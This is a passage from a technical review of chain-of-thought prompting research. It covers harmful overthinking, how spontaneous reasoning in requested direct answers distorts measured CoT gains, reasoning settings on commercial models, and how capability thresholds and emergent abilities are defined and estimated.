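Qwen3 reached the right answer while reasoning and then lost it on 22.1% of GPQA questions, but reasoning still raised its score by 18.8 points compared with answering at once. Harmful overthinking can therefore occur without a negative CoT gain, because reasoning can ruin some answers and still help overall, as the step-by-step prompt did for PaLM on GSM8K. But one of the image models, ThinkLite-VL, scored 75.7% without reasoning and 75.1% with it on one benchmark, so reasoning ruined more answers than it corrected there.

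The last column is not a realistic target, because a model has no sure way to identify which of its answers is right. The column also includes lucky guesses. A model that picked one of four options at random five times would hit the right one at least once 76% of the time, and Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA ran to about 125 lines, which leaves room for several guesses. Luck matters much less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so those percentages are rough. Caldarella and colleagues found more abandoned answers on questions without options than on multiple-choice ones, which suggests that guessing isn't the main cause.

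Shortening the reasoning did not solve the problem. When the researchers stopped the image models once their answer had stayed the same for two steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of abandoned right answers rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Stopping early may have prevented the models from correcting themselves later.

The method would work equally well on reasoning produced by a prompt. Applying it to the face or grammar task could show whether GPT-4o had the right answer before it started writing out its reasoning.

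### Stronger models and larger losses

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, reasoning hurt weaker models, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than larger ones. Large models such as GPT-4o occasionally did as well with reasoning as without it, but they rarely did better.

On the face task, the largest losses were among models that scored between 44% and 66% with direct answers. The weakest models had little accuracy to lose, and the task may have been too easy for the strongest models for reasoning to do much damage. Measured harm can therefore grow with ability before it shrinks, and is not limited to weak models. GPT-4o lost about a third of its correct answers on the grammar task because it did so well without reasoning.

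Step-by-step prompting can therefore harm capable models, not only those below some level of ability. Some of the best models of 2024 did worse with the prompt on all three tasks where Liu and colleagues expected harm, and every top-tier model did worse with it on clinical text. The palindrome result shows that built-in reasoning can also reduce a capable 2026 model's accuracy, at least when the prompt contains examples.

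## When the direct answer already contains reasoning

The direct score is harder to measure than the CoT score, because a model asked for only the answer may write out its reasoning anyway. The direct score then includes part of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain from CoT is too small. Measured losses can also shrink, because harmful reasoning would lower both scores.

Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. Some prompts requested a bare answer or gave examples of one, and others contained just the question. Not all 20 comparisons concern chain-of-thought; one is about emotional appeals in prompts. The researchers also ran a large experiment with baselines that prevented reasoning and baselines that allowed it. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model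 gained more from "Let's think step by step".

### One question, three conditions

The main group consisted of 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered every question in three conditions. One MATH-500 question is about Remmy, who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 but has forgotten how, and asks what number he should multiply 10 by instead. One of the Qwen3 models, with 30 billion parameters, replied as follows:

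| Condition | What the evaluator did | Length of reply | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline | Asked for only the final answer, without any working | 84 tokens, with working | 3/2 (right) |
| Forced baseline | Made the same request, wrote the opening of the answer box for the model and allowed 16 more tokens | 12 tokens | 10 × 3/2 (wrong) |
| Zero-shot CoT | Added "Let's think step by step." | 218 tokens | 3/2 (right) |

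In the first row, the model did not follow the request and explained how to divide by a fraction. When the box was already open, it had no room to explain, and it wrote the whole multiplication instead of the requested number.

The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers. Ariel and colleagues held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings after finishing the other analyses. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

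Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout, and each model's gain is an average over them. Most of the results use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only if it is in the required box. Content scoring also accepts correct answers in the wrong format. On GSM8K, length limits cut off only about 0.2% of the replies with chain-of-thought.

The paper repeats the experiment on seven more models. One is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The paper calls the other six "larger", although two have only 9 and 14 billion parameters. The remaining four have 70 to 675 billion.

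### How often models reasoned anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. A model's w is the share of its requested answers that are long. Calculating w requires counting tokens but not knowing the right answers.

The average w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but w varied widely between models. On GSM8K, some models almost never gave a long answer and others always did.

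A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers and look for at least one step toward the solution that the question does not state. It found such a step in at most 1% of short answers on each of the three main benchmarks, but in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Multiplying the long-answer figures by w, the share of requested answers that were long, suggests that 27% of all requested answers contained reasoning on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500 and 14% on BIG-Bench Hard.

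Models wrote more on harder questions. For every 10 points of difficulty, the odds of a long answer rose by about 11% on both mathematics benchmarks. Models therefore tend to reason without being asked on the questions where reasoning is most likely to help.

The wording of the request had a large effect on w. On GSM8K, w was 100% when the prompt did not mention working, and still 33% when the prompt included the order "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested. The 100% figure fits the small gains that Khan and colleagues found on GSM8K, since their plain prompt did not mention working either.

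Changing the wording also provides the best evidence that the reasoning itself raises the direct score. In 13 models, w on GSM8K varied by at least 20 percentage points across four of the wordings, and requested accuracy rose with w in all 13. Each model is compared with itself, so differences in training or size can't explain the result.

### Reasoning with the switch off

Independent tests on other models agree. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with built-in reasoning switched off or, for one that had no off setting, at its minimum. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained an explicit step of reasoning. These are the percentages of replies that did:

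| Kind of question | No instruction about reasoning | Told to answer "without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On GSM8K and MATH, the two open-ended benchmarks, models reasoned in most of their replies even when explicitly told not to. Telling them not to reason also lowered accuracy on those benchmarks by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning could be fully switched off.

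The format of a question, as well as its content, affects whether a model reasons in its answer. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers in two ways. The yes-or-no version proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the open-ended version gave no options. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original questions, compared with 37% for the yes-or-no versions and 90% for the open-ended versions.

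A requested baseline can therefore distort comparisons between tasks, because it understates the gain more on open-ended mathematics than on yes-or-no questions. In Ariel and colleagues' data, symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when measured against requested answers, and 18.2 points more when measured against forced ones. Reasoning helps most on symbolic problems under both baselines.

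How well the switch works depends partly on training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning often appeared in the mode that was supposed to exclude it. A different mix and order of training data nearly halved the length of replies in that mode on MATH-500, without lowering accuracy.

### Two ways to the same score

Two of the additional models show how a requested baseline can mislead. The table gives their GSM8K results with content scoring, in percent, with gains in points. (The gains come from unrounded scores.)

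| Model | w | Requested | Forced | CoT | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 41.4 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 0.3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

When asked for only the answer, Mistral Large 3 and Llama both get about 56% right, and both seem to gain about 40 points from chain-of-thought. But Mistral reaches 56% with almost no written reasoning, while Llama gives long answers to two questions in five. In the forced baseline, Llama gets only 34.5% right, so it depends on written reasoning much more than you would infer from its 56%. Measured from this baseline, its gain from chain-of-thought is 20 points larger than Mistral's instead of slightly smaller.

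Ariel and colleagues compared every possible pair of the 29 models in this way. Changing the baseline reversed the order in 83 of 406 pairs on GSM8K (20%), 84 of 406 on MATH-500 (21%) and 68 of 378 on BIG-Bench Hard (18%), where the comparison covered only 28 models. Many reversals involve small differences, but the order also changed in 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs where the two models' gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines.

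Chance variation between prompts can't account for this, because changing only the template reversed just 4% to 8% of pairs. But the one-in-five figure is less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs overlap and ten of the 29 models are Qwen models. When the researchers allowed for the choice of model families, the plausible range on GSM8K ran from 10% to 39%.

### The corrected gain

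If long requested answers are as accurate as answers with chain-of-thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then a model's requested score is a mixture of the two:

requested accuracy = w × CoT accuracy + (1 − w) × forced accuracy

Subtracting this from CoT accuracy gives an estimate of the gain over the requested baseline, which Ariel and colleagues call the corrected gain:

corrected gain = (1 − w) × gain over the forced baseline

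The effect can be large. When asked for only the answer on the 398 MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max gave a long answer 79% of the time. Chain-of-thought raised its score by 16.0 points over forced answers but by only 2.7 points over requested ones. The formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested answers, close to the measured 2.7, so the model's spontaneous reasoning explains nearly all of the difference between the two gains.

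The model also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all the templates. Scores are in percent and gains in points, with strict scoring.

| Benchmark | w | Requested | Forced | CoT | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

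Claude Opus 5 read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers and found a reasoning step in all of them. Reasoning helps Qwen4-Max a good deal on MATH-500, but it appears to barely help on mathematics when the baseline is the model's answers to prompts requesting a direct answer, because most of those answers already contain reasoning.

When forced to answer in no more than a few words, Qwen4-Max got 90.2% of the GSM8K questions right, compared with 10.4% for text-davinci-002 with direct answers in 2022. Qwen4-Max may have memorized some of the answers, since the questions have been public for years. Either way, a model that scores this high has little left to gain on GSM8K under any baseline.

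The two assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. On MATH-500 questions where the requested answer was long, the 29 models got 38.0% right with that answer, 17.7% with a forced answer and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Long answers therefore gave much, but not all, of the benefit of full reasoning. On the other questions, where the requested answer was short, the models got 24.3% right with that answer and 27.9% with a forced one.

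Even so, the correction brings the rankings closer together. On MATH-500, the forced-baseline gain orders 84 pairs differently from the requested-baseline gain, while the corrected gain orders only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the number of pairs ordered differently falls from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helps only with content scoring.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Whether the gain from chain-of-thought rises with ability bears on whether it requires a minimum capability. Ariel and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gains of the 29 models, using direct accuracy as the measure of ability. They took accuracy and gain from different templates so that a lucky score on one template could not create a trend. Each slope is the change in gain, in points, for each additional point of direct accuracy, with the 95% interval in parentheses.

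| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 (−0.675 to 0.210) | 0.343 (−0.249 to 1.065) |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 (−0.295 to 0.642) | 1.066 (0.623 to 1.591) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 (0.196 to 0.444) | 0.823 (0.572 to 1.100) |

On GSM8K, whether stronger models appear to gain more or less from chain-of-thought depends on which baseline measures their strength. A model whose requested score is 10 points higher gains about 3 points less, while one whose forced score is 10 points higher gains about 3 points more. Both intervals include zero, so these data don't establish whether weaker or stronger models gain more. They do establish that the two slopes differ (by −0.663, with an interval from −1.160 to −0.347).

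The results are clearer on the other benchmarks. On MATH-500, the gain rises steeply with model ability when measured against forced direct answers, but hardly at all when measured against requested ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rises against both baselines, but more than twice as fast against forced answers. Across the three benchmarks, the corrected gain accounts for 79% to 102% of the difference in slope, so most of that difference comes from spontaneous reasoning.

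Part of the problem is that spontaneous reasoning raises a model's requested score and lowers its measured gain at the same time. A model that often reasons without being told to will look both more capable and less in need of the prompt. Ariel and colleagues therefore also used an outside measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By that measure, gains rose with ability under both baselines on all three benchmarks, and again more slowly under the requested one. (On GSM8K, the intervals still included zero.)

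Comparing models by size gives a less consistent picture. The researchers compared models within eight series, each containing one developer's models from the same generation in several sizes. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of the eight series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, they gained more in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. So the forced baseline makes the overall rise with ability steeper but does not always favor the larger model.

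### What the baseline does to a threshold

The choice of baseline affects which models gain most from chain-of-thought far more than it affects which models gain at all. In a group that included models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the median gain on GSM8K was 50.0 points over requested answers and 58.9 over forced ones. Ariel and colleagues gave chain-of-thought to every model whose gain in a trial exceeded a threshold. With thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 points, switching baselines changed the decision for only 3% to 16% of models.

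Chain-of-thought didn't usually hurt the smallest models either. Depending on the benchmark and baseline, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy in zero to three of the eight series. These results therefore give little support, under either baseline, to the claim that the prompt makes small models worse. But none of these models was as weak as the smallest ones of 2022, so the results can't show how the prompt affected those.

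A threshold set at a larger gain is more sensitive to the baseline. Suppose chain-of-thought counts as worthwhile on mathematics if it adds at least 10 points. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max gains 16.0 points against one baseline but only 2.7 against the other, which uses requested answers. A researcher using requested answers might conclude that the most capable model no longer needed written reasoning, even though most of its direct answers contained it.

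Where the effect is close to zero, whether chain-of-thought helps or hurts can also depend on how the evaluator obtained the direct answer. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought scored an average of 0.9 points higher than requested answers but 1.3 points lower than forced ones.

### How both kinds of report can be right

Weaker models can gain most in one study and stronger models in another if the studies use different baselines. Suppose a weak model gets 20% right when forced to answer directly and 60% with chain-of-thought, and never reasons when asked for only the answer. Its gain is 40 points whether direct answers are forced or only requested. A stronger model gets 40% right when forced and 95% with chain-of-thought, a gain of 55 points. If it still reasons in 80% of its responses when asked for only the answer, its gain over that baseline falls to about 11 points. The weaker model therefore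 benefits more from being told to reason, even though the stronger one benefits more from the reasoning itself.

The history of the research fits this explanation. Kojima and colleagues found that gains grow with model size, and their setup left little room for reasoning in direct answers to arithmetic problems. The direct answers in Wei and colleagues' tests probably contained little reasoning either, because the prompts included examples with bare answers. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five such examples cut w on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. By contrast, Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that older and smaller models often benefit most, and they used requested baselines.

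This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed. Models from 2022 had less training in written solutions and probably reasoned less without being told to. The best recent models also have less room to improve. Even against forced answers, Qwen4-Max gained only 15.0 points on its 100 MATH-500 questions, compared with a median of 43.6 for the 29 open models on the full set. Ariel and colleagues showed that the baseline can produce such a conflict, but they did not rerun the earlier studies with a different baseline, so they did not show how much of the actual disagreement it caused.

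The same distortion affects other prompting methods. Putting five example questions with only their final answers before a GSM8K problem lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples probably taught the models to answer briefly, so many of them skipped reasoning they would otherwise have done.

### Where the measurements break down

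Reply length is a poor sign of reasoning when the answers themselves are long. Many HotpotQA answers are names that use up much of the 16-token limit, and only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. Raising the limit to 64 tokens missed most of the answers that contained reasoning. The corrected gain therefore failed on HotpotQA, where changing the baseline reversed 84 pairs of models and the correction left 88 in the wrong order.

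Forcing an answer can also change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters got 36.2% of MATH-500 problems right when asked for only the answer, and 50.7% when the evaluator forced an answer by opening the answer box for it. The two scores should have been similar, because the model rarely gave long answers when asked for only the answer. Nobody has explained the gap. Leaving this model out changed the share of reversed pairs only slightly.

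Most models in Lei and colleagues' study reacted the opposite way. Four of them got 83.8% of open-ended mathematics problems right with reasoning switched off, and 32.8% when the evaluator started the answer and scored the first box. Much of that drop must come from losing the visible reasoning. But the models also left some boxes empty or unclosed, or wrote their working inside them, so part of the drop may come from formatting.

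Answer formatting can distort the measured gain from chain-of-thought even more than the choice of baseline does. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often wrote the right option in a form that strict scoring rejects, so its forced baseline was 19.8% with strict scoring and 65.8% with content scoring. Its gain from chain-of-thought was 69.1 points with strict scoring and 26.4 with content scoring.

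### Which baseline to use

If a company's software asks a model for only the answer, the requested baseline lets the company measure how much accuracy it would gain by asking for reasoning instead. Any reasoning the model already does counts as part of its current performance. The comparison should use the company's exact prompt, since different wording can change the result considerably.

The forced baseline is better for testing whether a model benefits from written reasoning at all, and so for looking for a capability threshold, because it comes closer to comparing written reasoning with none. Forcing an answer can disrupt a model, so an evaluator should also check that forced answers are about as accurate as short requested answers to the same questions, and that the scoring program can read both.

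Confusing the two baselines can lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use it for only a third of its models and chooses the ones that gain most. If the team chose by gains over the forced baseline but ran the rest with a plain request for the answer, it would lose 8.8 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500, compared with choosing by the right baseline. The opposite mistake lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't know which baseline will apply can split its trial questions evenly between the two, which limited the worst loss on all four benchmarks.

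### Models that no longer give direct answers

Ariel and colleagues could measure both baselines because Qwen4-Max still lets users switch off its reasoning and write the start of its reply. Neither baseline is available in the usual way on some other flagship models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models reject requests that disable reasoning and requests that begin the reply, which rules out the forced baseline.

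Asking for a direct answer does not reliably prevent reasoning either. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. A strict length limit doesn't help, because hidden reasoning counts toward it and the model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text. The evaluator then gets an empty reply.

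Counting visible tokens would also give the wrong w for such a model. A one-word reply looks like a direct answer even if thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning came before it. An evaluator would have to count the tokens the developer bills for. Ariel and colleagues checked this for Qwen4-Max and found that Alibaba had billed no reasoning tokens.

Other developers' reasoning settings vary by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that always reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a setting of "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* gives low, medium and high as the only levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may write "reasoning-style text" in its reply even when a budget of zero turns reasoning off.

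Researchers can still compare reasoning with direct answers on open models and on many cheaper commercial ones. For a model like Fable 5.2, they can compare low reasoning effort with high, but that can't show how well the model would do with no reasoning.

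## How to define and estimate a threshold

When researchers ask how capable a model must be before zero-shot CoT helps, they may have any of three thresholds in mind:

- The above-zero threshold is the lowest level of ability at which the CoT gain is greater than zero.
- The minimum-gain threshold is the lowest level at which the gain exceeds some stated size, such as 5 or 10 points.
- The change-of-sign threshold is the level at which the gain goes from reliably negative to reliably positive, so that chance is an unlikely explanation on either side.

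The claim that small models get nothing from the prompt requires only an above-zero or minimum-gain threshold. If the claim is that the prompt hurts small models and helps larger ones, the gain must change from negative to positive. The minimum-gain threshold is usually the most useful for deciding whether to use the prompt, because written reasoning takes time and money. Ariel and colleagues accounted for this by subtracting the required gain from the measured one. If reasoning has to add 10 points to be worthwhile, a model that gains 12 has a net gain of 2 points.

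### The thresholds for PaLM

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the three PaLM models that Kojima and colleagues tested on GSM8K. The gains were 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.5 at 62 billion and 30.5 at 540 billion. To estimate where the gain passes 5 points, we can draw a straight line between the last two results, with size on a logarithmic scale (every doubling covers the same distance). The gain rises by 27 points between them and needs only the first 1.5 to reach 5:

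size = 62 × (540 / 62)^(1.5 / 27) ≈ 70 billion

| Threshold | Estimate for PaLM on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Above zero | 8 billion parameters or fewer |
| Minimum gain of 5 points | About 70 billion |
| Minimum gain of 10 points | About 104 billion |
| Change of sign | None in this range |

The evidence for the above-zero estimate is weak. A gain of 0.3 points is four questions out of 1,319, from about 28 right answers to about 32. Even if the model kept all 28 and added four, chance would produce a four-to-none split about 12% of the time, and any other pattern of changes would be weaker evidence. Detecting a true gain that small with 80% probability would take about 38,000 questions. A large enough test can detect almost any gain, so the smallest model with a "significant" gain depends partly on the number of questions.

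The minimum-gain estimates are rough too. If the scores with and without the prompt came from separate samples of questions, the gain at 62 billion parameters could plausibly be between 1.3 and 5.7 points. That uncertainty alone would put the 5-point threshold between about 50 and 80 billion. Assuming a straight line adds more uncertainty, because if the gain stayed near 3.5 points for most of the range and then jumped, both thresholds could be close to 540 billion.

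PaLM has no change-of-sign threshold here because none of its three models got worse. The best zero-shot example of such a threshold is Gemma 3 on the medical exam questions in MIRAGE, where the prompt hurt the model with 4 billion parameters and helped the one with 27 billion. Both changes were larger than 3 points on thousands of questions, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

All three definitions assume that a gain, once it appears, persists in stronger models, which isn't always true. Even compared with forced answers, Qwen4-Max gained only 6.1 points on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. That gain would meet a 5-point minimum but not a 10-point one. For a benchmark that strong models have nearly solved, researchers should also report where the gain falls back below the minimum.

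### The dispute over sudden abilities

The jump from 3.5 to 30.5 points looks like an ability switching on. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which popularized this idea, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper also applies the term to prompting techniques that have no effect or hurt performance until a model is large enough.

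In their list of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues put zero-shot CoT at 175 billion parameters, citing Kojima and colleagues. That is the size of the smallest original GPT-3 model that clearly gained, but the next smaller one tested had only 6.7 billion. The list also includes a 40-million-parameter model that used written steps to add eight-digit numbers after being trained on that task. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these sizes.

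Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size. If the answer has L tokens and counts only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

If an answer has five tokens and each is independently correct with probability p, raising p from 60% to 90% raises the chance that the whole answer is correct from 8% to 59%. A score that counts the wrong tokens would improve steadily over the same range.

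To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size, but the number of token errors in the same answers fell smoothly. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. They concluded that some published examples of sudden abilities were products of the measurement, but did not claim that such abilities never occur.

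Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answer as model size increased, even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they wrote that this did not explain why accuracy later rose or let anyone predict the model size at which it would.

### Later replies

The strongest evidence for real thresholds comes from studies that track how well a model predicts text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training, and compared their scores with the training loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and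 GSM8K, models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% (e^−2.2).

On MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, the probability of the right option also stayed flat until about that point, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues did not make this check on GSM8K. They used few-shot CoT there and collected no direct answers, so their result shows when CoT accuracy begins to rise, but not when CoT begins to beat a direct answer.

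Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck in training can also produce a jump. They trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, some copies learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The smallest networks to succeed had three layers, but most copies succeeded only at larger sizes. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

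Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored at about that level or higher. The split remained when they used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring alone did not cause it.

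Two other studies of small models also support real jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links them to when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to for a task, which varies with the random seed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and gradual under another. Plaat and colleagues still described the suddenness as contested in their 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

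### What the dispute means for CoT gains

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies closely to chain-of-thought because the step-error model is all-or-nothing in the same way. In this invented example, the problems take eight steps, and each model is 10 percentage points more accurate per step than the one before. The gain is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Accuracy per step | CoT accuracy | Direct accuracy | CoT gain |
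|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 70 | 5.8 | 4 | +1.8 |
| 80 | 16.8 | 7 | +9.8 |
| 90 | 43.0 | 12 | +31.0 |

The gains look much like PaLM's, although the models' skill at a single step does not change suddenly. A sharp rise in the gain is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. The similarity doesn't prove that PaLM improved in the same way, since Kojima and colleagues did not measure accuracy per step.

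Another check is to measure the gain in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. PaLM's gains, from the smallest model to the largest, become about 0.14, 0.44 and 1.66. The gain rose more between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones, by a factor of more than eight in percentage points but only about four in log-odds. The increase is therefore smoother in log-odds but still accelerates.

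A gain above zero in points is also above zero in log-odds, so switching scales does not affect the above-zero and change-of-sign thresholds. It does change a minimum-gain threshold, because a 10-point gain can be a small or large change in log-odds depending on the starting score. The scale also affects the interpolation. If PaLM's direct and CoT scores each followed a straight line in log-odds, the gain would reach 10 points at about 135 billion parameters instead of 104 billion.

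Log-odds also help explain why gains can rise with ability and then fall. If reasoning always added 1.66 to the log-odds, it would raise a score of 2% by about 8 percentage points, a score of 50% by 34 and a score of 90% by 8.

The threshold still matters even if the curve is smooth, because a user who needs correct final answers gets little from a model whose steps are slightly better but whose answers are still nearly all wrong. The dispute matters for forecasting, because near-zero gains in small models don't show that a somewhat larger model will gain nothing.

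### Size, compute or measured ability

To locate a threshold, researchers need a scale on which to line up the models. Parameter count is the usual one, but it ignores how long a model trained. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, takes account of both. Wei and colleagues' list gives these figures, in units of 10²³ operations:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute |
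|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 |
| PaLM | 62 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 5.0 |
| Gopher | 280 | 5.0 |

Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of compute, although Gopher is four times the size. Training the smaller PaLM model took almost as much compute as training GPT-3. That PaLM model also took more than twice as much as a LaMDA model of similar size, which may partly explain why it gained far more from few-shot CoT.

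Compute predicts average performance fairly well. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, which covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and earlier results predicted later ones moderately well. But compute doesn't measure the quality of the training data, and instruction tuning can greatly change how a model responds to the prompt.

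Training loss reflects both data and compute, and in Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss had about the same scores regardless of size. But they kept the text, tokenization and architecture fixed. Different companies measure loss on different text, split into different tokens, so their models' losses are not comparable. Scores on other benchmarks are therefore the most practical scale for comparing model families.

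### Forecasting gains from other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed a way to use such scores. Researchers who study scaling usually train their own series of models, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for performance across many benchmarks, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. With a single ability, the idea comes down to two equations:

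ability = a + b × log(training compute)

log-odds of a benchmark score = c + d × ability

Each model family has its own a and b, and each task has its own c and d. Once researchers know a task's c and d, they can predict a new model's score on it from the model's ability alone, even if the developer has not published the model's compute.

To forecast the gain from CoT, Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to fit one curve to scores with reasoning and another to direct scores. The predicted gain at a given ability is the distance between the curves, and the threshold is the ability at which that gain reaches a stated size. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, Ruan and colleagues found that ability predicts the benefit of CoT. Microsoft's Phi models were a partial exception because they began to benefit at a lower ability but then improved more slowly, so a threshold from one model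 family may not fit another, even on this ability scale. The forecast also may not carry over to "Let's think step by step", because each method was tested with a single prompt and the direct prompt included examples that contained only answers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a similar, ready-made scale, and Ariel and colleagues had index values for all 29 of their open models. For each additional index point, the gain over forced answers rose by 1.16 points on MATH-500 (95% interval 0.78 to 1.48) and by 1.04 on BIG-Bench Hard (0.88 to 1.22). On GSM8K the estimate was 0.68, with an interval that included zero. These slopes don't identify a threshold. Most of the models already gained more than 10 points, so the study had too few models with smaller gains to show where the gain began.

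If a capability index includes the benchmark under study, a model that scores unusually well on that benchmark will look more capable for that reason alone. Many of the index's scores may also come from models that reasoned before answering, which makes it harder to separate capability from skill at written reasoning. A researcher can guard against both problems by building a simple index from other tasks that the models answer without reasoning first.

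### False thresholds from scoring and wording

A floor effect can hide a threshold when a model's accuracy is already near zero. PaLM with 8 billion parameters could lose at most 2.1 points on GSM8K, so a change in the sign of the prompt's effect would have been hard to detect.

Errors in extracting answers can make a threshold appear where none exists. If small models tend to stray from the required format after a long explanation and large models do not, the measured gain from step-by-step prompting will go from negative to positive with size, even if the reasoning helps both equally. Extraction errors can also inflate gains. Ariel and colleagues tested a Qwen3.5 model with 125 billion parameters that usually ignored the request to put direct answers in a box. On GSM8K, strict scoring gave it 11.4% accuracy when asked for direct answers and a gain of 85.4 points from step-by-step prompting.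 Content scoring gave 40.2% accuracy and a gain of 56.8 points.

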